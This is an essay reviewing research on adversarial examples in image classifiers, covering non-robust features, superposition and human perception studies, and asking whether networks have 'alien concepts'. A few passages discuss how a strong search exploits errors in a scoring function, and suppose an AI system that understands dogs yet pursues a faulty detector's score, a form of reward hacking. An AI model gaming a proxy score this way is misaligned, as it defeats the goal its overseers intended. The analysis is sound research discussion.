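*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) uses "strange intelligence" for a mixture of abilities and failures that does not follow familiar human patterns. Such a mixture may be enough to support Krueger's warning about trust, whatever concepts a system has.

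### Perception without reflection

Another objection is that findings about classifiers may not carry over to more capable systems. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* described a vision model as "raw perception without any kind of reflective error correction loop". On this view, people in unfamiliar situations supplement eyesight by thinking in words, trying things out and passing on what they learn.

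A second commenter there thought it was a mistake to compare a whole brain with a single network, because a brain has many interacting regions that learn from different internal signals. A network with one training objective should resemble at most one of these regions.

Visual illusions show how the rest of the brain can correct a first visual impression. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal after we measure them, but we no longer believe they are, and if we cut a plank to match each line, we would cut both planks to the same length. If we judged human concepts from the first visual impression alone, we might conclude that people have an odd concept of length.

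A system that reasons could have good judgement despite poor perception. If its classifier labelled a dog as a frog, the system could notice that the animal barked and look again. A classifier alone cannot do this, so its failures are weak evidence about systems that reason.

But reflection needs independent information. A reasoning system that received only a standard network's final representation could hardly tell apart the matched photographs from Engstrom et al., however long it thought. It would need input from a different sense or a different network.

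A third commenter mentioned the Go program KataGo, which remains vulnerable to adversarial opponents even though it learned mainly by playing against itself. KataGo also looks many moves ahead, but this doesn't fully protect it, perhaps because it evaluates the positions at the end of its search with the same network whose errors the search would have to correct.

### What the defenders can say

Defenders of the alien-concepts view can accept the example of the blind person but deny that a classifier is in the same position. Her concept of a dog rests on much more knowledge than the cues she uses, so if a misleading bark fools her, she is mistaken by her own standards. A classifier has only a function from pixels to scores. Nothing else in it determines what "dog" covers, so its category is the strange set of pictures that score highly.

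We call the network's answers wrong because people chose the training labels to mean dogs. One might argue that the labels therefore determine the category, but training on them does not give the network our standard. The network cannot detect that a high-scoring picture is not a dog.

I think this reply wins less than it seems to.

If a category that consists only of cues counts as a concept, then classifiers do have alien concepts, but we can infer little from them about systems whose categories involve much more than cues. If such a category does not count as a concept, then classifiers have no concepts, so their errors cannot show that they have alien ones.

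Davis argues that a strong search exploits errors in the function guiding it. This argument avoids the problem because it does not depend on what a concept is. Suppose someone paid the blind person for every bark her microphone picked up. She might play recorded barks through a loudspeaker, and her excellent concept of a dog would only help her choose a convincing recording. Similarly, an AI system could understand dogs as we do and still pursue a high score from a faulty dog detector.

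How much harm this does depends on the kind of error. Let a plan's score be its true value plus an error, where both follow bell curves centred on zero and are independent of each other. If the errors are half as widely spread as the true values, the expected true value of a plan with score s is

s · 1 / (1 + 0.5²) = 0.8s

A harder search then still finds better plans, and only a fifth of the apparent gain is illusory. Errors that are rare but very large are much worse, such as when one bad plan in a million gets the top score. Adversarial examples look more like these rare, large errors.

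Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, is less worried by the comparison. In his 2025 essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he accepts that image models classify pictures in a somewhat inhuman way, but points out that they can still be reliable enough for practical use, even on pictures unlike those they trained on. He suggests that AI systems with alien motivations might be similar. This is plausible for a system that handles situations as they arise, but less reassuring for one that searches widely for unusual plans.

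### What would have to be true

The artefact objection succeeds only if the invisible patterns depend on how networks process pictures. If they do, they should change or disappear when researchers process the same scenes in a very different way. If the patterns persist, and especially if they change when the objects physically change, they are probably real features that people overlook.

If the sensory objection is right, a system that misidentifies something should still reason about it in a familiar way. Researchers could test this with a system that answers questions about images, by altering a photograph of a panda until the system calls it a gibbon and then asking what the animal eats and how it moves. If the system described an animal that eats fruit and swings through trees, it would have mistaken a panda for a gibbon while having an ordinary concept of each. Answers that fitted neither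 animal but stayed consistent across many altered pictures would be much better evidence of an alien concept.

If reflection is what classifiers lack, attacks should succeed less often when a system has time to think, more views of the object, and checks that don't rely on its original representation. This would make the system safer only if its goals also depended on the corrected judgement. Davis's reply would still apply to a system that corrected its beliefs about dogs but kept pursuing the detector's score.

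## Do non-robust features belong to the data or to the network?

Since 2019, several groups have run experiments that help show whether the invisible patterns are in the photographs or are artefacts of how a network stores what it has learned. If they are in the photographs, classifiers may detect something that people miss. If they are artefacts, "alien concept" is the wrong name, because the network could be storing ordinary concepts in a form that is easy to disturb.

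### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

An ordinary attack follows the gradient towards a wrong label, and on the way it can pick up real evidence for that label. Nakkiran gives the example of a dog that an attacker wants a network to call a plane. Planes usually appear against blue sky, so the attack may make the picture slightly bluer. To get adversarial examples without such evidence, he trained ten more networks of the same design on the same pictures and searched for the small change that made this sum as low as possible:

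L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

Here f is the network under attack, t is the wrong label, y is the true label, and the fᵢ are the ten other networks. The first term pushes f towards the wrong label, and the second keeps the other networks on the true one. A change that really made the picture more like a plane would push all eleven networks towards "plane", so the search should avoid it.

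Nakkiran then tried the altered pictures on a newly trained network that he had not used in the search. He also repeated the fixed-rule experiment, labelling each picture as the next class on the list.

| Attack | Limit on the change | Fools the original network | Fools a new network | New classifier, true labels | New classifier, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 of 255 steps per pixel value | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
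| Nakkiran's | 8 of 255 steps per pixel value | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary | Total size 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's | Total size 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His changes to the photographs fooled the network they were made for almost every time, but hardly ever fooled another network. Classifiers trained on the changed photographs learned to recognise the visible classes under the wrong names, as a person would if taught with the same labels. So most photographs have some slightly altered versions that one network misclassifies because of quirks specific to that network, and those errors are not evidence about what photographs contain.

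Engstrom and colleagues, the MIT group, accepted that such errors exist but replied that fixing them will not make adversarial examples go away, because other adversarial examples exploit patterns that help with classification. Nakkiran agrees that ordinary attacks find useful patterns, and he had to add a term to his search for adversarial examples to keep those patterns out.

The rows for ordinary attacks also qualify an earlier result. In the MIT experiment, the new classifier relied much more on the invisible change than on the visible class. In Nakkiran's repetition with a limit on each pixel value, it relied more on the visible class, by 40.4% to 23.7%. The balance seems to depend on the details of the attack and the training, so the argument for alien concepts shouldn't assume that networks rely more on the invisible change.

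He also built a task with no fragile patterns. The pictures were all black or all white, with a little random noise in each pixel, and a tenth of the labels were wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a simple rule about brightness withstands any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. He trained a ResNet18, a smaller version of the ResNet-50, on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 then reversed its answer on almost every test picture. The same network had been robust after a single pass through the data. Here the fragility came from memorising mislabelled pictures, not from an alien concept of black.

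Nakkiran's sharpest objection is that the definition of a non-robust feature is vacuous, because every set of pictures has features that meet it. For any robust feature, one can define a second that has the same value on every picture that can actually occur, but the opposite value on slightly altered pictures that never occur. This second feature predicts the label but fails under attack, so it counts as useful and non-robust. I think he is right that the definition cannot settle whether the patterns belong to the data or to the network. The relabelling experiments are better evidence, because in them a new network has to learn something from the changes and then use it on untouched photographs.

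### Making a non-robust feature by hand

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, avoided the complications of deep networks by looking only at weighted sums of pixels. For a sum with weights a, usefulness under attack splits into two parts:

E[ y · f(x) ] − ε · ‖a‖ / ‖a‖_Σ

The first part is the feature's ordinary correlation with the label. The second is how far an attacker with budget ε can push the feature, relative to how much it normally varies (‖a‖_Σ). Goh computed both for a standard set of basic patterns in CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs. The patterns with fine detail were less useful and easier to push. None of the patterns was both very useful and fragile.

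But he could make such features by combining patterns. In his first construction, he took all the patterns below a certain level of robustness, gave each a plus or minus sign according to which class it weakly favoured, and added them up. The sum was useful and non-robust. This is the artificial task of Tsipras and his co-authors carried out on real photographs. Anyone with the photographs and a computer could find the same sum without a neural network, so it is clearly a pattern in the data.

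The second construction mixes a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. Suppose the first has a correlation of 0.8 with the label and an attacker can shift it by 0.1, while the second has no correlation with the label and the attacker can shift it by 2. If the two are unrelated, an equal mixture, rescaled to the usual variance of one, has a correlation of 0.8/√2 ≈ 0.57, and the attacker can shift it by about 1.42. The mixture counts as a useful non-robust feature under the MIT group's definition, although all its usefulness comes from the robust half. The group's fixed-rule experiment rules out this case. Goh was surprised that the experiment could separate his two constructions, and he considered finding a definition that does so an open problem.

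### Pieces of familiar patterns

A pattern can be in the data and still be nothing strange. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, asked what non-robust features respond to, and distinguished three types of feature:

- Type A features are robust and respond to patterns people recognise, such as the shape of a dog.
- Type B features are non-robust and respond to small pieces of those same patterns, such as the texture of a dog's nose. Alone, the piece may look meaningless.
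- Type C features are non-robust and respond to accidents of the collection of pictures that have nothing to do with the visible animal.

To look for Type B features, they combined two of the MIT constructions. They trained classifiers on the random-label and fixed-rule datasets, which should have made the classifiers learn mainly from invisible changes. They then tested these classifiers on pictures filtered through a robust model, which should contain only robust patterns. A classifier that had learned only Type C features would have no features it could use in these pictures.

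The fixed-rule classifier is again the stricter test, since robust features can only lower its score. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, where guessing gives about 11%, it scored between 21.8% and 24.4% on the pictures filtered through robust models. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, it scored only 11.1% to 14.3%. The random-label classifier scored 21.4% to 23.4% on CIFAR-10, but some robust information may have leaked into its training.

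Springer and colleagues conclude that non-robust features "may not be so weird, after all". The ImageNet figures support this reasonably well, the CIFAR-10 figures only weakly. In both cases, the support depends on the filter removing everything fragile. A search that freely adjusts pixels could bring back fragile patterns along with the robust ones, which would raise the scores without any Type B features.

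They also asked whether networks share their robust features more than their non-robust ones. A standard classifier scored 58.3% on pictures filtered through another standard network, and 79.9% when the filter was a slightly robust network. Pictures filtered through a standard network still look like the random photograph that the search started from, and this visible content also pulls the classifier towards wrong answers. The lower score therefore doesn't by itself show that much of what a standard network relies on is unique to that network.

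Their transfer experiment does not have this problem. They made adversarial examples aimed at a particular wrong label and tested them on networks of other designs. Examples made with a standard network mostly failed to produce that label, while examples made with a slightly robust network succeeded far more often. If attacks worked mainly through strange patterns that all standard networks share, we would expect the examples made with a standard network to transfer best.

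### Other ways of training

All the classifiers so far learned from labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on the same pictures without labels, using three methods. Contrastive learning trains a network to represent two altered versions of one picture similarly, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion trains it to remove noise. After training, they added a simple linear classifier to each network's representation and measured its accuracy as a fraction of what the same method achieves with ordinary pictures. They call a feature truly useful only if it does well under all the methods.

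On CIFAR-10, the worst score across training methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust features. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, non-robust features scored 0.645 when training used labels, 0.141 under diffusion and 0.074 under contrastive learning. Li and colleagues compare non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone adds to training pictures to trigger a certain answer.

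The comparison goes too far, because nobody planted these patterns and they help classify ordinary photographs. The main test also seems unfair, because a network trained without labels will represent what is plainly visible in these pictures and has little reason to keep the faint change that matches the label. It would do badly on the test even if that change were a real sign of a frog.

Two of their other results avoid this difficulty. In the first, they extracted non-robust features from a contrastive network, starting from random noise so that there was no misleading photograph underneath. Another contrastive network reached 60.0% accuracy with these pictures, a network trained with labels reached 18.7%, and networks trained by the other two methods stayed near the 10% expected from guessing. The second result is that adversarial examples transferred well between three architectures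 trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same.

So the kind of task matters more than the design of the network. This changes how we should read the MIT finding that different designs share the same cues, because those designs all had to name the object in a picture. The result also supports one defence of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is that a pattern that helps to answer "frog" may help to predict little else. The separation is not complete, though. An attack on the contrastive loss lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, but when Li and his co-authors reduced the attack to its simplest form, accuracy fell to 33.2%.

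They also re-examined the robust dataset, which had seemed to show that well-chosen pictures can make an ordinary classifier robust. Under AutoAttack, a stronger collection of attacks, a classifier trained with labels on their version kept 18.9% accuracy at the limit of 0.5, not far below the 21.9% in the original experiment. But accuracy fell to 8.2% when they trained without randomly flipping and cropping the pictures. Among networks trained by all four methods on a similar robust dataset, the least robust withstood the attack on 0.23% of pictures. The choice of pictures is evidently one of several influences on robustness.

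### Three features in two dimensions

The superposition account starts from the network's storage. Suppose a layer has only two numbers but the network needs to keep track of three things: fur, wheels and feathers. It can give each a direction in the plane, with 120 degrees between them, and store a picture as the sum of the three directions, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is present. To read off the fur, it measures how far the stored point lies along the fur direction. The result is

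fur − ½ · wheels − ½ · feathers

because directions 120 degrees apart have an overlap of −½. In superposition, a network stores more features than a layer has dimensions, and this unwanted mixing is called interference.

It does little harm on normal pictures, because few things have fur, wheels and feathers at once. A picture with fur alone gives readings of 1 for fur and −½ each for wheels and feathers, and the network can discard the negative ones. But an attack can succeed if the network reports fur only when the fur reading is above 0.5, and a picture has a fur value of 0.6 and values of 0 for wheels and feathers. An attacker lowers the fur value by 0.06 and raises the other two by 0.06 each. The fur reading falls to 0.54 − 0.03 − 0.03 = 0.48, and the network no longer reports fur. With three dimensions, the reading would have been 0.54 and the attack would have failed.

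The effect grows quickly with the number of features. If 100 features shared 20 dimensions and every pair overlapped equally, each overlap would have a magnitude of about 0.2. An attacker who could change every feature by ε could move any one reading by about 21ε.

On this account, the network's concepts might be exactly the same as ours. The added pattern looks like noise to us because it contains faint traces of many unrelated things. The attack includes them only because the network happens to store them near the concept it targets.

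### Tests of the superposition account

Nelson Elhage and colleagues proposed the connection in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They trained very small networks to compress a list of features and reconstruct it. When features were rarer in the data, the networks packed in more of them per dimension, and the networks' vulnerability to attack rose almost in parallel. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to guess how much of the vulnerability in practical networks has this cause, because they thought there were other good explanations.

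The parallel curves could have another explanation. A network that represents more features gives an attacker more features to use, which could make it fragile whether or not those features interfere with each other. There is also some doubt about the measure, because it depends on the size of the network's weights. In many networks, one can enlarge a layer's weights without changing any decision. But these small networks use the same weights to encode and decode, so enlarging them would spoil the reconstruction.

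If crowding causes fragility, we might expect deep networks with narrow layers to be less robust than shallow, wide ones of equal size, since each narrow layer has to carry the information in fewer neurons. Huang and co-authors reported the opposite in 2022. Defenders of the crowding account can answer that two networks with the same number of neurons and the same features need not differ in superposition, so this result is hard to count as evidence for either side.

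In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis repeated the small-network experiment with 100 features and 20 dimensions. They found a correlation of about 0.99 between features per dimension and vulnerability to the kind of attack Elhage and her colleagues had used. They also tested the reverse direction, and found that adversarial training made the networks store fewer features per dimension. In the pair they examined closely, interference in the ordinary network was about twice that in the robust one. Vulnerability also depends on how features are arranged, since networks departed from the general trend and became less vulnerable for a while when they stored features in opposite pairs.

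Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a realistic network, so the researchers needed an indirect measure for ResNet18. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activity from a large dictionary of features with only a few active at a time. The autoencoders rebuilt the activity of robust networks more accurately than that of standard ones. Adversarial pictures also activated more dictionary features than ordinary pictures. In the last stage, under the stronger of two attacks, they activated about 351 features, compared with 126 for ordinary pictures.

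Gorton and Lewis could think of no other reason why robust networks should be easier to rebuild, but there is one in the MIT account. If photographs contain many useful fragile patterns, adversarial training teaches a network to drop them, which leaves it with fewer features to store. Superposition would decrease as a result, and the measurement would be the same.

The most exact test is by Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, which appeared at a major machine-learning conference in 2026. They used an artificial task in which the correct class is always the one with the most evidence in the input, so they could check whether an attack had changed the right answer or only the network's. For an attack from class s to class t, they proved that the best change to the evidence for class i is proportional to

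vᵢ · (w_t − w_s)

where vᵢ is the direction in which the network stores that evidence and the w's are the directions along which it reads off the classes. The usual search found nearly the same changes. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the match was 0.97 for 6 classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. When a network had a dimension for every class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example at all.

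Their results on transfer bear most directly on whether non-robust features belong to the data or to the network. When the inputs were unrelated to each other, networks that started from different random weights arranged the classes differently, and an attack on one network worked on another only 5% of the time. When inputs for certain pairs of classes tended to occur together, 33% of attacks transferred. When each class tended to occur with its neighbours on a circle, a stronger pattern, the networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement and 98% of attacks transferred. So even if no fragile pattern in the data predicts the label, attacks can transfer between networks as long as the data lead the networks to store things in the same places.

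Stevinson and colleagues then tested vision transformers, networks that process a picture as a grid of patches, on photographs. They passed the representation through a narrow layer just before the class scores. An attack that made the network classify a truck as a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", much as the overlaps between stored classes predicted. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten. The networks with two dimensions were also poor classifiers, with 58.7% accuracy compared with 89.3% for those with ten.

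Those figures suggest that crowding among the classes plays a limited role. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, where the overlaps predicted little about them, and the second-to-last layer of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier has far more than ten. But a network may not use all its dimensions. When Stevinson and co-authors trained networks without a narrow layer but with a stronger penalty on large weights, the number of dimensions in use fell from 29 to 6 and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Earlier layers may also be crowded with features that nobody has labelled. The paper claims that superposition is enough to produce adversarial examples, but leaves open how many real ones it produces.

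### Which of these explanations can be true together

Most of these explanations can be true together. The errors Nakkiran describes, which are specific to one network, exist alongside patterns that several networks share. Li and his co-authors disagree with Ilyas and colleagues mainly about what to call a real feature. Ilyas and colleagues require only that a pattern predict the label, while Li and his co-authors also require it to be useful for other tasks. Type B features could be among the things that a crowded layer stores. Superposition is also compatible with patterns in the data, because the relations between things in photographs influence where a network stores them, and so which small changes will mislead it.

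The two views conflict only if someone claims that superposition explains everything. The classifiers trained on wrong labels were tested on unaltered photographs, and an overlap inside the first network cannot put information into those. Something in an ordinary picture of a frog must therefore resemble what the attack added. Gorton and Lewis suggest that attacks contain "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits", from which a new network can learn. They may be right, but they did not test this. One could test it by repeating the relabelling experiment on the artificial task of Stevinson and his co-authors, where every input is plain evidence for one class. If a new network still learned the true classes from changes that only exploit overlaps, the MIT result could be explained without fragile patterns in photographs.

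Until someone does this, a modest version of the claim that classifiers detect real patterns stands. Photographs contain information about what they show that classifiers use and people don't notice. That information need not be about anything unfamiliar. Some of it may be the texture of a dog's nose, and some may be the sum of thousands of tiny differences in brightness between pictures of trucks and pictures of frogs. No experiment has yet measured, in one realistic network, how much of a typical attack works through such information and how much through crowded storage or plain error.

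How much each cause contributes matters for translating between a network's concepts and ours. If crowding is the main cause, the network already contains familiar concepts, and the difficulty is finding and separating them, as sparse autoencoders try to do. If fragile patterns in the data are the main cause, separating the network's features would give us a long list of accurate but unfamiliar cues, and we would still have to work out what each one indicates.

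## Do human-looking gradients show human-like concepts?

Standard networks have noisy input gradients, while robust networks have recognisable ones. Researchers have found explanations for both that have little to do with concepts. On the alien-concepts view, noisy gradients are a sign of foreign concepts, and recognisable gradients show that training has brought a network's concepts closer to ours. This reading is appealing because input gradients seem to show directly what a network has learned to look for. Experiments on people, and a recent attempt to measure the size of a network's categories, compare networks with human vision more directly.

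### Recognisable gradients without an attacker

At first, recognisable gradients could have been a side effect of adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, looked for them in classifiers made robust by a different method, randomized smoothing. A smoothed classifier makes many noisy copies of a picture, runs a network on each copy and averages the scores:

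f̂(x) = E[ f(x + η) ]

Here f is the network, and every number in η comes from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Two pictures that differ slightly have almost the same noisy copies, so the averaged score changes only slowly as the picture changes. We can therefore calculate a distance within which no change to the picture can alter the answer.

Kaur and her co-authors used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs with added noise of σ = 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. They altered photographs to raise the score of a chosen class, allowing a total change of 40. The altered pictures took on recognisable features of the new class, as they do with adversarially trained networks, while those made with a standard network only looked grainy. The results often lacked overall coherence. A picture of a solar dish, for instance, contained several overlapping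 dishes. With σ = 1 the pictures tended to show one whole object, while with σ = 0.25 they showed scattered pieces of it.

Kaur and colleagues judged the pictures by eye and did not establish the cause. Their result still matters here because photographs, labels and a general requirement for smoothness were enough to produce human-looking gradients. The random noise carries no information about which differences people notice, because it changes a picture equally in every direction and the researchers choose only how much to add.

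A later paper, *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022), shows that the loss of a classifier trained on noisy pictures contains a hidden gradient-alignment term. It presents this as further evidence that robust training teaches a classifier something about what pictures look like, in addition to how to label them.

### Why robust gradients resemble photographs

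Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer a geometric explanation of recognisable gradients. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and photographs occupy only a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pictures. A small change to a photograph can stay on this surface, such as turning an animal's head a little, or leave it, such as adding static. On their account, a model has recognisable gradients when it responds much less to changes that leave the surface than to changes along it.

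A camera with two pixels shows how this works. Suppose both pixels always record the same brightness, so that every photograph lies on the line x₁ = x₂, and compare two classifiers with these scores:

f(x) = x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂)

g(x) = ½(x₁ + x₂)

On every photograph, x₁ − x₂ is zero, so both scores equal the brightness and the classifiers always agree. But the gradient of f is (11, −10), which brightens one pixel and darkens the other, a pattern found in no photograph. The gradient of g is (½, ½), which brightens both. If an attacker raises x₁ by 0.05 and lowers x₂ by 0.05, f changes by 1.05 and g does not change.

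Srinivas and his co-authors proved that the two properties are equivalent for very small random noise. The share of the gradient's squared length that points off the surface equals the share of the model's squared response that comes from noise off the surface. In the example, this share is 99.8% for f and zero for g.

They also explain why robust training should favour classifiers like g, although the usual methods penalise sensitivity in all directions equally. An accurate classifier must respond to changes along the surface, because those turn one class into another, so making it less sensitive to them reduces its accuracy. Training can make it less sensitive to changes off the surface without reducing accuracy, since the training photographs contain no such changes. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a rigorous proof for real networks.

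Their experiments mostly fit the account. They trained ResNet18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 by three robust methods, each at many strengths, and estimated the surface of photographs with a network that compresses and rebuilds pictures. Stronger training at first made the classifiers less sensitive to changes off the surface, while their sensitivity to changes along it hardly changed. Their gradients also became more similar to the direction in which an image generator would move a picture to make it more probable. With still stronger training, the classifiers stopped responding to changes along the surface too. Accuracy then fell steeply, and the gradients became less recognisable again.

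So more robust networks do not always have more human-looking gradients. The similarity measure also relied on the internal activity of AlexNet, an early standard classifier, rather than on people's judgements, although other researchers had found that the measure matches human judgements well.

Srinivas and his co-authors proved that the gradient of the best possible classifier points only along parts of a picture that carry information about the label, but their explanation also assumes, without proof, that such a gradient looks meaningful to people. In the MIT group's example of two bell-shaped clouds, however, the best classifier's gradient was 79 degrees away from the visible difference between the classes. If real photographs contain fragile patterns that predict the label, as the relabelling experiments indicate, the best classifier would use those too. So sensitivity off the surface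 can explain much of the noise in standard gradients, but perhaps not all of it.

### What a gradient leaves undecided

The two-pixel classifiers weaken the first half of the alien-concepts reading, because one of them measures only brightness on photographs even though its gradient looks like noise.

A network could also have human-looking gradients without having human-like concepts. Suppose someone trained a robust network to put dogs, crabs and bottles in class A, and cats, birds and trucks in class B. No human concept groups things this way. If the geometric account is right, the network's gradients would still show muzzles, claws and wheels, because those features distinguish A from B in photographs. A viewer would recognise each feature but wouldn't know why dogs, crabs and bottles belong in the same class.

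Recognisable gradients show that a network is sensitive to some of the same cues as people. They don't show which things the network groups together or what it can infer about the members of a group, so they don't establish that it shares human concepts. To test whether gradients reveal a network's groupings, researchers could easily train robust networks on arbitrary groupings and ask viewers to guess them from the gradients.

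### Asking people to guess the machine's answer

Adversarial pictures seem alien partly because we assume that no person would see what the machine sees. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2018) tested this assumption in eight online experiments with 200 subjects each, except the last, which had 400. In all but one, subjects learned that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures and had to match the answers to the pictures.

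| Pictures | What subjects chose between | Subjects who beat chance | Pictures with agreement above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 abstract patterns | The machine's label and a random one | 98% | 94% |
| The same patterns | The machine's first and second choices | 91% | 71% |
| The same patterns | All 48 labels | 88% | 79% |
| The same patterns, with the question "What is this?" | All 48 labels | 90% | 81% |
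| 8 pictures resembling television static | The 8 pictures, for a given label | 81% | 100% |
| 100 altered handwritten digits | The other nine digits | 89% | 73% |
| 22 photographs with a patch of noise in one corner | The machine's label and a random one | 87% | 100% |
| 106 three-dimensional objects with a misleading texture | The machine's label and a random one | 83% | 78% |

The percentages of subjects make the effect look larger than it is, because they include subjects who did only slightly better than guessing. In the first experiment, subjects agreed with the machine on 74% of choices, where guessing would give 50%. When subjects had 48 labels to choose from, the machine's label was among their five most popular answers for 63% of the patterns, compared with about 10% by chance.

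Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, disputed the conclusion. They found that agreement was weak and varied a lot across people and pictures. Much of it seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour, helped by the short list of answers. When they controlled for the choice of pictures, answers and attack in five further experiments, agreement dropped to near chance.

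The changes in these pictures were also easy to see. In some of the digits, the attack had altered 14% of the pixels. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the famous altered panda. They argued that such cases may tell us little about how people classify objects, because the change may be too small for the eye to detect, or even for a monitor to display.

They also suggested why the machine's answers seem strange. People distinguish between looking like a thing and appearing to actually be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. A classifier cannot express this distinction because it has to choose a label from its list. When it labels an orange blob "bagel", the label may indicate only that the blob looks more like a bagel than like the other options, as a person's answer would if they had to choose between "bagel" and "pinwheel".

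### Small changes that bias human choices

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, used changes closer in size to those that fool machines. They first showed 38 people pictures very briefly and asked them to choose between each picture's true class and the class the attack aimed at. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 32 steps out of 256. People's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher than when the same change was turned upside down. However, a change that large may simply hide part of the object.

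Three larger experiments, with 389, 396 and 389 people, avoided that problem. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like a given class. The changes were limited to 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps. In one experiment, participants might see two pictures of an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They chose the one that looked more like a cat in some trials and more like a truck in others.

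People's answers leaned in the direction expected from the attack. On average, they gave the predicted answer between 3 and 7 percentage points more often than the 50% expected from guessing, and this bias grew with the size of the change. They answered different questions about the same pair of pictures differently, so they cannot simply have been choosing the more distorted picture.

With the smallest changes, participants in the omelette experiment followed the attack on 52% of trials. A network that had played no part in making the attack followed it on 85.3%. We can compare these figures by treating each choice as a comparison of two noisy impressions. The strength of the evidence is then proportional to z, where Φ(z) is the proportion of choices that follow the attack. This gives

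z = 0.05 for people, and z = 1.05 for the network

so the network responded about 20 times as strongly. Inattention explains little of the gap. If people had guessed on a tenth of the trials, their figure for the rest would be only 52.2%.

These results suggest that people are sensitive to at least some of what the attacks add, so at least part of the difference between people and networks is one of degree. The experiments cannot show that all of it is, because an attack may combine patterns that people respond to faintly with others they do not respond to at all. Pictures that biased another network more also tended to bias people more, but the correlations were weak, between 0.13 and 0.29. Chance variation in people's answers would lower these correlations, and so would a real difference in which patterns matter to people and to networks.

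Veerabadran and colleagues also compared attacks made with a convolutional network to attacks made with a self-attention network, which can relate distant parts of a picture. When people had to choose directly between the two, they tended to prefer the pictures made with the self-attention network. That network relied somewhat more on shape, and its changes followed edges more closely. This suggests that people respond mainly to the parts of an attack that have visible structure.

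### Changes that people do see

People respond much more strongly to attacks made with a robust network. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) recruited 119 people online, who saw a picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of nine classes, such as dog, bird or crab. The attacks used ResNet-50 models that differed only in the strength of their robustness training.

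The researchers allowed a total change of up to 30, because people's answers are stable under random noise of that size. At this limit, attacks made with a robust model changed about 90% of people's answers. When the attack aimed at a particular class, people chose that class about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Attacks of the same size made with a standard model had almost no effect. The results were nearly the same whether people saw the picture for a tenth of a second or most of a second.

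A total change of 30 is small compared with the typical distance of 130 between two photographs, but it is ten times the limit in the MIT experiments on similar pictures. Spread evenly, it changes each pixel value by about 20 out of 255, so the changes can be easy to see. An attack might paint a recognisable cat's face over part of a dog. Someone who then answers "cat" has described the new picture reasonably well, which is different from the error GoogLeNet made about the panda.

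The robust models were still good at finding efficient changes. Gaziv and colleagues compared them with blending in a photograph of the target class. The best robust model needed a total change of 9 to get people to choose the target class more than 10% of the time, while blending needed 47. This model had trained only against changes of up to 3, so its agreement with people extended well beyond the range used in training.

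The agreement was incomplete, since people typically needed a change about twice as large as another robust model did before their answers changed as often. Here too, the difference was one of degree, and training had greatly reduced it. Davis's hope that better training can remove squiggles is based on an experiment of this kind.

### Measuring the size of a network's category

All these experiments start from a photograph and examine images close to it. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, a preprint from March 2026, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli tried to measure the whole set of images that a network assigns to a class with a probability above 0.9, whether or not they resemble photographs.

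To sample this set, they started from random static and adjusted the pixels until the probability of a class such as "cat" passed 0.9. They repeated this with new static up to a million times, then used two methods to estimate the dimension of the resulting collection, which is roughly the number of independent ways its pictures vary.

The first is the participation ratio. It uses the variances λ₁, …, λ_D of the collection along D perpendicular directions, chosen so that the variation in one is uncorrelated with the variation in the others:

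d = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

If the pictures vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, d is 9/3 = 3. If one of the three variances is a hundred times as large as each of the other two, d is about 1.04.

The other method compares each picture's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In a d-dimensional set, the second distance is more than μ times the first with probability μ⁻ᵈ. The second-nearest neighbour is more than 10% farther away than the nearest about 83% of the time in two dimensions, but only 15% of the time in 20. For high-dimensional sets, this method needs an impossible number of samples and underestimates the dimension.

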